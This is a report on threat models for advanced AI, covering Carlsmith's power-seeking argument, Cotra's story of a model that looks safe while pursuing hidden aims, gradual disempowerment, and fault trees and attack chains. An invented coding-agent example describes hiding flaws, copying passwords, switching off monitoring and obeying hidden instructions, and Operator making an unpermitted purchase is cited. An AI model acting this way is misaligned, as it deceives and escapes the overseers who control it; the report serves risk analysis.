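# Threat models for advanced AI: from general arguments to specific deployments

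## What a threat model is, and how general or specific it can be

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about, including who or what causes it, by what means, and under what conditions. Engineers first wrote threat models for software, to find ways an attacker might break into a product. Researchers who study advanced AI have borrowed the term for a wider set of threats, such as a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a break-in, or an AI system that, without being told to, works against the people running it.

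These accounts vary widely in detail. One may be a general argument that any very capable system with the wrong aims would try to gain power, without specifying what the system is, who built it or when. Another may cover a single model at one company and list the files it can change. A threat model's level of abstraction is how much it leaves open about the system and its surroundings.

### From computer security to AI

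In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack, who led the design of one version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, writes that Microsoft employees did important early work on threat modelling between roughly 1999 and 2012. Four questions came out of that period, and their wording settled between 2006 and 2014. A team first asks what it is working on, and often answers with a diagram of how data moves through its product. It then asks what can go wrong, and looks for weak points. Next, it asks how it will respond to each problem, and decides whether to remove it, reduce it, accept it or pass the risk to somebody else. Finally, it asks whether it did the job well, and checks whether the exercise was worth the effort.

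Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, later adopted the questions almost word for word in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, which Tufts University dates to 2020. The manifesto describes threat modeling as the analysis of "representations of a system". A representation is simplified, so someone has to choose what to leave out. The manifesto lists the search for one perfect representation among the practices that hinder threat modeling, because a second representation of the same system may reveal different problems.

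Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates three ways an organisation can run a language model (train its own, operate somebody else's, or call one over the internet) from four uses (attack, defence, business services and software development). Each of the twelve combinations raises different concerns. For example, a company with a public chatbot needs safety tools around the model, while a company that sends requests to another firm's model has to consider what information each request reveals. According to the post, much of the published guidance on AI risk is unclear about which scenario it covers.

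In ordinary security work, a threat model treats the system as the target of an attack, but in AI safety the system is often the source of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "threat modelling" in both senses within a page of each other, first for finding threats and vulnerabilities "to a system" and then for mapping how AI-related risks may materialise. Here, the term has the second, broader sense.

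The best-known definition of a threat model among researchers who worry about AI systems with aims of their own comes from Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind. In his February 2021 talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model and a risk model. The development model explains how a very powerful AI system comes to exist. The risk model explains how that system then leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.

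Shah's examples show why a threat model is not much use without both a development model and a risk model. The old picture of an AI system that maximises some quantity, and gathers power and resources to do so, is a risk model with no development model. Readers can infer remedies from it, such as building systems that maximise less hard, but they can't tell whether anyone will ever build a maximiser. A threat model based on the language models and trial-and-error learning systems that laboratories were already building has a plausible development model, but without an account of how harm follows, nobody can tell which remedy would help.

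Shah's own candidate threat model combined the two parts. In it, engineers train neural networks on many different tasks until the networks develop general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts competently and keeps its large influence but no longer does what people want. Shah conceded on one of his slides that the field had no compelling examples yet. According to the announcement *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, a researcher with a good threat model can judge a piece of work by how much less likely it makes the scenario.

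Shah's definition covers only existential catastrophe, which is too narrow for anyone who also cares about harms such as the theft of a customer database. But its two-part structure also works at a smaller scale. For a company, the first part explains how a particular model came to be in its systems with particular powers, and the second part describes what happens next.

### Hazard, threat, pathway, harm and risk

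Shostack chose the words "what can go wrong" partly to stop teams from arguing about what a threat is. AI researchers have also argued about the term. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that "threat" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve "threat modelling" for the part of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm.

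Industry definitions also tend to focus on people who might misuse AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defines threat modelling in terms of how "threat actors" might use the most advanced models, and a developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a very similar definition. But the Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also lists autonomous behaviour among its main risk areas, including systems that pursue objectives nobody programmed. A definition that requires a malicious actor doesn't fit that area well, so this report uses "threat" to mean anyone or anything that could initiate harm, with or without intent.

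The neighbouring terms are easier:

- A hazard is a potential source of harm. Chin usually treats a dangerous ability of a model as the hazard, such as biological knowledge that could serve medicine or weapons.
- A pathway is an ordered chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm.
- A harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, lost money or a hospital without power.
- A risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

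A large hazard can therefore carry a small risk if some step on the pathway almost always fails. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI model's abilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because the outcome also depends on who uses the model and how vulnerable the targets are.

System-safety engineers use "hazard" differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. By this definition, the hazard might be that a model skilled at hacking holds permissions its task does not require, rather than the skill itself. Holding such permissions is the first entry on a list of eight in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). This definition is useful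 in practice because an organisation can withdraw a permission far more easily than it can remove a skill.

Four more terms name things that people often confuse. A capability is what a model can do when it has the means and tries. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. An affordance is a resource or channel through which a deployed system can act, such as internet access or a code interpreter. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance for a given action.

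*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a small incident that involves capability, affordance, permission, and propensity. A user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but Operator bought the item without asking. It had the capability to complete a checkout and the affordance of a working shop, but not the user's permission. OpenAI had also trained it to ask before irreversible actions, so the purchase is weak evidence about its propensity, though one purchase cannot show how often it would do this.

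Finally, threat models differ in the source of the harm. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm. In loss of control, people lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), divides the field into four categories: misuse, misalignment (a system with aims its makers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks.

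Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argued that as AI systems become agents, able to carry out long tasks by themselves, misuse will consist of giving one an instruction and leaving it to act. What happens next would look much like a system acting on bad aims of its own. The defences also overlap, since detecting a model that suddenly switches to a hidden plan is technically similar to detecting one in which somebody planted a backdoor.

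Ngo is probably right about the later steps, but misuse and loss of control are still worth separating because the first step determines what evidence an analyst has to collect. For misuse, the evidence concerns uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of success, or lowers the cost, compared with working without it. For loss of control, the evidence concerns propensity.

### Four levels of abstraction

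No standard scheme sorts threat models by how much detail they specify. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report significant disagreement over how finely a model should divide a chain of events. This report uses the four levels below, but three or six could also be reasonable.

The table illustrates all four with the worry that a coding agent undermines the organisation that runs it. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software with limited supervision. The figures, model and company are invented.

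| Level | What it fixes | The coding-agent worry at this level |
|---|---|---|
| General argument | A kind of system, with certain abilities and aims (its own or a user's), and a class of harm | An AI system that writes software faster than people can check it, and whose aims differ from theirs, could use that software to weaken their control. |
| Pathway | An ordered chain of events from a source of risk to a harm | A coding agent with unintended aims hides a flaw in a routine update, a hurried reviewer approves it, the update goes live, and the agent uses the flaw to copy passwords and switch off its monitoring. |
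| Measured pathway | The same chain, with test results or estimates for a named model | When testers tell it to, model M hides flaws that reviewers miss in 30 of 100 attempts, but it tries this unprompted in only 1 of 2,000 ordinary tasks. |
| Deployment analysis | A named model in a named setting, with its tools, permissions, users and safeguards | At company C, model M can merge its own changes into the payment system overnight, it holds a password its task does not need, and alerts about its behaviour reach a human only if another AI model passes them on. |

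Each row adds something a critic can dispute. Nobody can test the first row directly. The second assumes that a reviewer misses the flaw, so a critic can ask how often reviewers do. The third gives an answer for one model, which more tests could overturn. The fourth includes three of the eight hazards from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*: excess permissions, output accepted without an independent check, and monitoring data that only automated components filter before a human sees it. All three are facts about company C, and a different company could run the same model without any of them.

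The worry also has a misuse version, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document that the agent processes, and the agent plants the flaw on the outsider's behalf. Only the first step of the pathway changes, and the deployment analysis stays almost the same. But because the outsider supplies the intent, the analyst now needs to know how often model M follows hidden instructions, which the figure of 1 in 2,000 doesn't measure.

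### Why one level is not enough

A general argument covers many futures because it does not depend on details such as which company builds the system or which programming language the system writes. It can also remain valid through several generations of models, but no engineer can act on it. Much of the writing on loss of control is this general. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reviewed 40 scenarios from the literature and found only 12 that were concrete. Shostack describes a similar temptation in security, where practitioners keep widening their analysis for fear of missing threats that only show up in a broad view. As the scope grows, they have less influence over what it covers, and a smaller share of the analysis leads to anything they can do.

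Adding detail to a threat model also makes it more likely to be wrong. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵), and further details can only lower it. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a post about existential risk from DeepMind's safety team, gives this as a reason to limit detail, although the team wanted enough to be useful. However, the companion *Threat Model Literature Review* praises one well-known argument for breaking its conclusion into separate claims, because this helps people estimate probabilities and find exactly where they disagree.

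A specific analysis also leaves most cases out. Ngo's example is a misaligned system that could be on a single server in the Bahamas, on an AI company's servers with a million users, or throughout a major military. One general argument covers all three cases, but they need quite different threat models. Jackson and colleagues point out that if someone adds up risks over only a fraction of the possible scenarios, the total is more like a lower bound. It can help to rank safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Their workshop participants also doubted that finer detail helps when data are sparse, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. The emerging view at the workshop was that the field should expect to need several models, because different decisions call for different ones.

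The levels depend on each other in practice. Without the general argument, the security team at company C might never ask whether its coding agent would tamper with its own monitoring, since no ordinary program has a motive to. The team also needs the deployment analysis to know which password to revoke.

### Backwards from a harm, forwards from a system

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to build a pathway. Analysts can start from an outcome, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could enable it, or they can start from what a model can do and project where that might lead. The Forum adds that effective threat modelling typically combines the two. Fault trees and attack chains are formal tools for building pathways.

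At company C, a backward search might begin with stolen payment records. Copying them takes a database password, which three employees and the coding agent have. The agent could therefore be a cause, and the next step is to ask why it would copy the records. It might have an aim of its own, follow an outsider's hidden instruction, or make an error. Searching backward keeps the analysis focused on harms that matter, but it can only start from harms that somebody has already thought of.

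A forward search begins with the agent and its affordances. The agent can edit code, run programs and, the team discovers, publish software packages that other companies download. A flaw in one of those packages would harm people outside the company, a risk the team would not have found by working backward from stolen payment records. But a general-purpose system can do thousands of things, nearly all of them harmless, so the analyst needs some idea of the possible harms to know which actions to investigate.

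Ideally the two searches meet. A feared harm that can't be traced back to any existing system may still belong in a general argument about future ones. If nobody has worked out what could pass through a channel leading out of the system, the analysis is incomplete, and the quickest fix may be to close the channel.

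## General arguments from what AI systems could do and want

The best-known general argument about loss of control is that money, information and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable AI system that ends up with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek them. This could happen even if nobody set out to build a malicious system. The general argument about misuse is simpler, because a person already has the bad aim and the system only has to provide the skill.

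### Why power is useful for so many goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists five that the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified: staying in existence, protecting one's goals from change, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove any after someone switches it off, and it can probably prove more with two data centres than with one.

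Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Suppose a system has a favourite among 100 outcomes, but nobody knows which. If the system can reach 10 of the outcomes, there is a 10% chance that its favourite is among them. If it gains enough money and computer access to reach 60, the chance rises to 60%. An outsider who doesn't know what the system wants can therefore still predict that it would gain from having more options.

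Plenty of misbehaviour doesn't involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A. That could do a lot of harm in town B, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from fixing it. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

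Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers systems that plan, that understand how power would help them, and that misbehave because they are planning towards a goal their designers didn't intend. He expects such systems, by default, to seek power in some circumstances. This is an empirical prediction that could fail. In his example, training might produce a grid system that schemes on behalf of town A but never considers a plan that involves gaining power. He suspects this would be hard to arrange, since the system would have to keep overlooking plans that it could easily recognise as useful.

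Carlsmith also gives a small example of the prediction coming true. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked a ramp inside their own room before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith is cautious about this example because the world was very simple and it is unclear how much the players planned.

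### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith turned the worry into an argument with six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

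| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
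| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will encounter, and he thought that strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

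Carlsmith didn't want anyone to rely on the 5% estimate. Using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without changing the six original figures. Rohin Shah, who tried the exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then said something like 4% would be fairer. The product is a lower bound because catastrophe could occur even if one of the premises were false. Some critics also think that multiplying many stages pushes estimates down.

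The breakdown is more useful than the total because people can revise one estimate at a time. For example, someone who is now certain of premise 1 and keeps the other five figures gets about 8%.

It also shows what would count against the argument. Premise 2 would look weak if companies found that collections of narrow tools could do the same work as planning systems just as cheaply. Premise 3 would be weaker if training against power-seeking kept working as systems became more capable and met unfamiliar situations. Premises 4 and 5 would be less likely if governments and companies responded to early accidents by fixing the cause.

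Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safe aims than it looks. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term aims might behave well long after deployment, because seeking power openly would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. A sceptic can fairly object that this makes the argument hard to refute by observing behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to observe systems that believe nobody is watching, or find a way to identify their aims by examining their internals.

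The premises leave open how developers train the systems, how many they deploy, and what permissions they grant. The only date given is a deadline almost fifty years after Carlsmith wrote. How far ahead a system plans could also matter a great deal, because a system that cares only about the next hour has little use for a plan that takes a year.

### When a person supplies the aim

The misuse argument has a parallel structure:

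1. Some person or group wants to cause serious harm.
2. They lack an ability that the harm requires, such as expert knowledge or enough skilled labour.
3. An AI system has this ability, and they can get it to help.
4. No other obstacle stops them.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit described misuse in similar terms. The summit's examples included new AI capabilities that help a bad actor carry out a biological or cyber attack.

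Hardly anyone doubts the first premise, which gives this argument a large advantage over the loss-of-control argument, where the system's aims are the most disputed part. The second premise is harder to judge. If would-be attackers have mostly failed because they could not buy materials or because they fell out with each other, even excellent advice would change little. The third premise requires a model both to have dangerous knowledge and to share it, but a model that has the knowledge will often refuse to share it.

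An experiment can test part of this argument. If people who use a model do no better at a relevant task than similar people who only have a search engine, the model probably isn't supplying the missing ability. However, that result would cover only one model and one task, and it could be out of date within a year, so the argument could still apply to the next model. Only a much broader finding would weaken the general argument, such as evidence that what people lack is nearly always something software cannot provide.

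Like its counterpart, the misuse argument leaves out training, deployment and timing. It doesn't cover whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, or whether anyone can download the model and strip out its refusals. It also doesn't cover how long attackers have a new ability before defenders can use the same model to repair their weak points, although a two-year head start is a different problem from a two-week one.

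### How DeepMind's team sorted the literature

In November 2022, DeepMind's safety team reviewed ten threat models in which misaligned AI leads to existential catastrophe. The team sorted them by what goes wrong technically and by how the catastrophe then happens.

One possible technical cause is specification gaming, in which the feedback during training rewards the wrong thing. Hadshar describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI player for hitting targets. The player learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. For example, researchers trained a player to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. Where there were many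 keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The route to catastrophe can also take two forms. A system may seek power, or many systems may interact in ways that people depend on and can't easily stop. Counting the ten threat models by cause and route gives this table:

| Route to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power | 1 | 5 | 2 |
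| Many systems interact | 2 | 0 | 0 |

DeepMind's team concluded that alignment researchers agree about the source of the risk more than their disputes suggest. That may be true, but their agreement shouldn't be counted as ten independent confirmations. Carlsmith, whose argument is one of the five in the largest group, admitted that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

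The boundary between the columns is also a bit arbitrary. The team counted feedback as good only if it rewarded exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would do, so a single bad example among millions was enough to classify a failure as specification gaming. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* criticises the sorting as too crude about the technical causes in some of the threat models.

The two zeros are one gap the team pointed out. Another, according to *Threat Model Literature Review*, is that Carlsmith's argument lacks a development model. Without one, his 65% for premise 1 has little visible support, and it's hard to turn the argument into concrete research questions. The review also calls for more discussion of whether such systems would seek power by default. As Shah argued in his 2021 talk, both halves of a threat model need to be about the same kind of AI, so an added development model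 would have to describe the kind of AI that Carlsmith's argument is about.

In a threat model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a company trains a single model, Alex, first on large amounts of data and then on many kinds of tasks with human ratings. Cotra assumes that companies are racing to build more powerful AI, that this method is enough to produce a system that can advance science, and that companies take only basic precautions. Alex becomes a good planner and learns that it is a model in training. It also learns what its human raters like, so it can earn more reward by looking safe than by being honest. After deployment, many copies of Alex do scientific research, people's control over them weakens, and seeking power becomes worthwhile for them.

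Cotra's version is much easier to attack than Carlsmith's, which is an advantage. A critic can point out that a company takes more than basic precautions, or that it releases a model in stages rather than deploying huge numbers of copies at once. The reviewers thought mass deployment was an unnecessary detail. They also thought almost any method of producing a capable, creative planner would lead to a similar threat. This suggests that some details could change without affecting the conclusion.

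The team's consensus threat model was closest to Cotra's. In it, developers scale up existing language models and train them further on human feedback, without many new breakthroughs. One system ends up planning towards an unintended goal, hides this, and seeks power, while the people in charge fail to respond adequately to earlier warnings. One team member later wrote that they still endorsed this picture but were unsure how likely language models were to hide such a goal.

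Few people had written anything even as specific as Cotra's story. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had written two of the ten threat models himself, guessed that this was mainly because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. Writers respond by being vaguer, and readers see little use in a story that won't come true. Such stories also take a long time to write, and publishing one is demoralising when somebody with the right background will immediately spot a mistake. If he is right, the shortage of detailed stories is poor evidence about the size of the risk, because they would be scarce whether the risk was large or small.

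### Does a reason to seek power predict that a system will?

All the power-seeking arguments depend on a step from what would help a system to what it will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

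The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but many writers define instrumental convergence as something like the first. Thorstad's examples include Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*. To illustrate the difference, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

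Carlsmith had already considered the objection that humans don't seem especially power-seeking. Most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, he wrote, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People look unambitious partly because their abilities are similar to their neighbours' and the law restrains them. A system that could gain power easily would be less restrained.

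This is a good answer to the claim that intelligent planners are naturally modest. It's a weaker answer to the bank example, because Thorstad assumes he would get away with the robbery and is stopped by his values. The disagreement is therefore about whether training gives AI systems values that would stop them in the same way, and whether those values hold when the potential gain is very large.

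Thorstad also argues that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to take over the world. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything lost. He says the known examples of goal misgeneralisation show nothing close to this degree of misalignment, and many involve very simple systems like the key collector. Language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. When Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

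That conversation is weak evidence. It shows that the model can describe what people consider right, but its answer about an imaginary situation is a much poorer guide to what it would do during a long task with real tools. In Cotra's story, Alex's good understanding of people is even part of the danger, because it helps Alex look safe. Thorstad's more basic point still holds, though. Showing that systems will be misaligned to some degree isn't enough, and the general arguments don't establish how severe the misalignment will be.

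Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to prove that keeping options open is useful for most possible reward functions. But what holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals a trained system is likely to have, because training selects among them, much as a novelist selects meaningful sentences from possible strings of letters that are mostly nonsense. Whether developers can select well enough is a question about real models, which a theorem about all possible goals can't answer.

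In October 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, but only a few debatable cases of goal misgeneralisation and no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Hadshar interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, and several said that experiments were only a small part of why they were worried. One gave theory about 60% of the weight and examples 40%, but admitted that the numbers were more or less made up. Another argued that the lack of dramatic failures was unsurprising, because a system can't make high-level strategic mistakes until it is capable of high-level strategy. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, so tests of whether models deceive people or seek power now matter much more than they did.

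### When it stops mattering who is in charge

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the idea of a misaligned coalition, a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Either the humans or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which. Ngo thinks that who is in charge makes no difference for most technical and policy work.

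Ngo would rather sort threats by the size of the coalition behind them. He argues, for example, that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though the threat is usually described as terrorists misusing a freely available model. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases a model to the public, and free models might help the defenders. So a restriction that makes sense against a small group could backfire against a large one, and classifying a threat only as "misuse" obscures this difference.

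The example also exposes a weakness in the standard misuse argument. A state with a weapons programme doesn't lack the ability to do harm, so the second premise is false. AI could still make its programme cheaper or faster, but that is a different argument and needs different evidence.

Ngo's proposal works well for people who guard computers or monitor what agents do. It works less well for a developer deciding what to fix, because knowing that some coalition is planning or doing harm doesn't tell the developer which remedy to use. If an obedient model is helping a criminal, the developer needs to cut off the criminal's access. If a model is working against an honest customer, the developer needs to retrain the model or take it out of service.

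### Harm without a culprit or a decisive event

In some threat models, nobody is to blame and there is no single moment when things go wrong. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls catastrophe that builds up through many smaller harms "accumulative risk", and Jan Kulveit and colleagues write about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence little by little. DeepMind's team had found two earlier stories of this type, shown in the bottom row of the table.

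In a scenario by Andrew Critch, companies that automate their management outcompete those that don't, and then the same happens with engineering and other jobs until almost no human workers are left. The companies trade mainly with each other and produce very cheap goods, but even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. Regulators can't keep up, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. Eventually production uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Which company automates first makes no difference, because competition would push any other company down the same path.

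In the other story, by Christiano, AI systems are especially good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and the measures people choose slowly drift away from what they care about. At first people notice and correct them. As the systems become more capable, the corrections fall further behind, until human values no longer shape where society is going. The reviewers read the story as not requiring any system to seek power.

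These stories have an advantage over the power-seeking ones because similar things already happen without advanced AI. Scientists chase publication counts, and social media companies chase outrage. But for the same reason, *Threat Model Literature Review* suggests that the result might be no worse than a society run by shareholders or corrupt officials. Without an opponent actively trying to keep control, people might also keep fixing their measures of success, perhaps with help from AI. Some readers of Critch's story thought the catastrophe would not happen if every AI system did what its own user wanted. Critch replied that people also have to solve the problem of cooperation. A company whose AI does exactly what the company wants can still end up in a race that it would prefer not to happen.

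A scenario in which catastrophe unfolds slowly, say over twenty years, also needs an explanation of why people ignore the warnings and don't stop it. If one system takes over in a few days, people have no time to react, so the scenario only needs an explanation of how the system became so powerful. Critch's explanation for the slow case is competition and dependence, and both can be checked. His argument would look considerably weaker if regulators forced a heavily automated industry to change course and the companies that complied stayed in business.

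Making these arguments more specific can hide risks that arise across many companies. An analysis of one model in one company could correctly show that the model does its job and that the company can switch it off. The same analysis could give the same result at every other company, yet the companies together might still be unable to switch their models off, because any company that did so alone would go bankrupt.

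## Turning a general argument into a step-by-step pathway

A general argument becomes a pathway when somebody fills in the events between the source of a risk and the harm. Touzet and colleagues list what a usable scenario must include: what starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the sequence of events that follows, the points where existing safeguards might work or fail, and the final harm. Carlsmith's premise that some deployed systems will seek power specifies almost none of this. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and computer security already had methods for working out these details, and AI researchers have mostly adapted those methods.

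### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one unwanted event and repeatedly asks what could cause it. The analyst connects causes with an AND gate if all of them have to occur, or an OR gate if any one would be enough. The analyst stops when people can check or estimate each remaining cause. The method requires a clearly defined harm and a good knowledge of the system around it.

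Here is a small fault tree for company C, the invented firm whose coding agent holds a password it doesn't need:

- Payment records leave company C. This requires all three of the following (AND):
  - Someone or something with the database password copies the records. Any of these is enough (OR):
    - An employee copies them.
    - The agent copies them in pursuit of an aim of its own.
    - The agent copies them because of an outsider's hidden instruction.
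    - The agent copies them by mistake.
  - The copy gets out (OR):
    - It goes out over the internet.
    - It goes out inside a software package that the company publishes.
  - Nobody stops it in time (OR):
    - The AI model that filters alerts doesn't pass one on.
    - An alert reaches a human too late.

A fault tree produces a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has 16 (4 × 2 × 2), and the agent appears in 12. Taking away the agent's password removes all 12, so the company can act without first settling why an agent might copy the records. Better alerts could remove all 16, but only if the company fixes both ways the alerts can fail.

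A tree's main weakness is that it contains only the causes somebody thought of. If nobody thought of an old backup of the records on a server with no password, the tree is wrong, and studying it won't reveal the mistake. A tree can also make causes look separate when they aren't. Suppose company C uses the same model to write code and to filter alerts. One hidden instruction could then cause both the copying and the missing alert.

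*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can yet break a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also find ways to fail that a fault tree leaves out. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs. This is a serious objection to a fault tree of a model's internals, but it has less force against the tree above, which treats the agent as a single part and otherwise deals with passwords, networks and alerts.

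### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one event, lists the conditions and safeguards that come into play after it, and checks whether each one holds. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model without enough safeguards, and the model can create convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving away passwords. The analyst then asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

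The finished tree shows a set of endings and the path to each, and some endings may be harms the analyst didn't have in mind at the start. But every answer is yes or no, so the tree can't represent a defence that detects half of the attacks. It also grows quickly, as ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 paths, and the analyst needs a new tree for each different first event.

Analysts often join the two kinds of tree in a bow-tie diagram, with a fault tree on the left, an event tree on the right, and one critical event in the middle. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which the critical event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left, such as limits on the agent's computing power, might prevent this, and barriers on the right, such as an internationally agreed shutdown procedure, might limit the damage. A company that draws this diagram may find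 that it has many barriers to prevent the event but almost none to limit the damage if it happens.

### Attack chains

Security analysts usually describe an intrusion as a series of stages. Two well-known versions are Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. ATT&CK lists 14 "tactics", or aims an intruder may have along the way, such as getting into a network, moving between computers and doing the final damage.

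*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses ATT&CK to build pathways for AI-assisted attacks on computer systems. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, decided against drawing a detailed attack tree for one typical network because real networks differ too much, data on particular network designs is scarce, and experts would have had to supply too many estimates. It preferred ATT&CK to the Kill Chain because ATT&CK's larger set of tactics suits both a hobbyist's simple attack and a state's complicated one.

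For each type of attack, the team went through the 14 tactics and kept only those where failure would stop the whole attack. It sometimes left out evading defences, because an intruder who has broken in and stolen the files must already have evaded them, and a separate step would count the same obstacle twice. Where an intruder had several methods available, the team used AND and OR gates and added a third kind, CHOICE, for cases where the intruder could try only one.

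The output is closer to a checklist than a timeline, because intruders skip tactics, repeat them and change their order. Moving between computers may also be easier the second time, because a method that worked once will often work again. The team therefore asked experts for a single probability covering every use of a tactic in an attack. It also treated each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure, so the model can't represent an intruder who steals half the files.

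*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in how finely to divide a pathway into steps. Small steps are easier to match with a test of a model, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But experts often know how an attack ended without knowing how the attackers did it. Someone who has studied attacks by states may have a good idea of how often they get into a network, but a list of methods for that expert to estimate one by one will leave some out. Several experts may also each picture a different method, so their combined answers describe an attack that could never happen. The team's rule was to stop dividing a step once an expert could estimate it, or once choosing smaller parts would add more error than it removed.

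### Rogue replication

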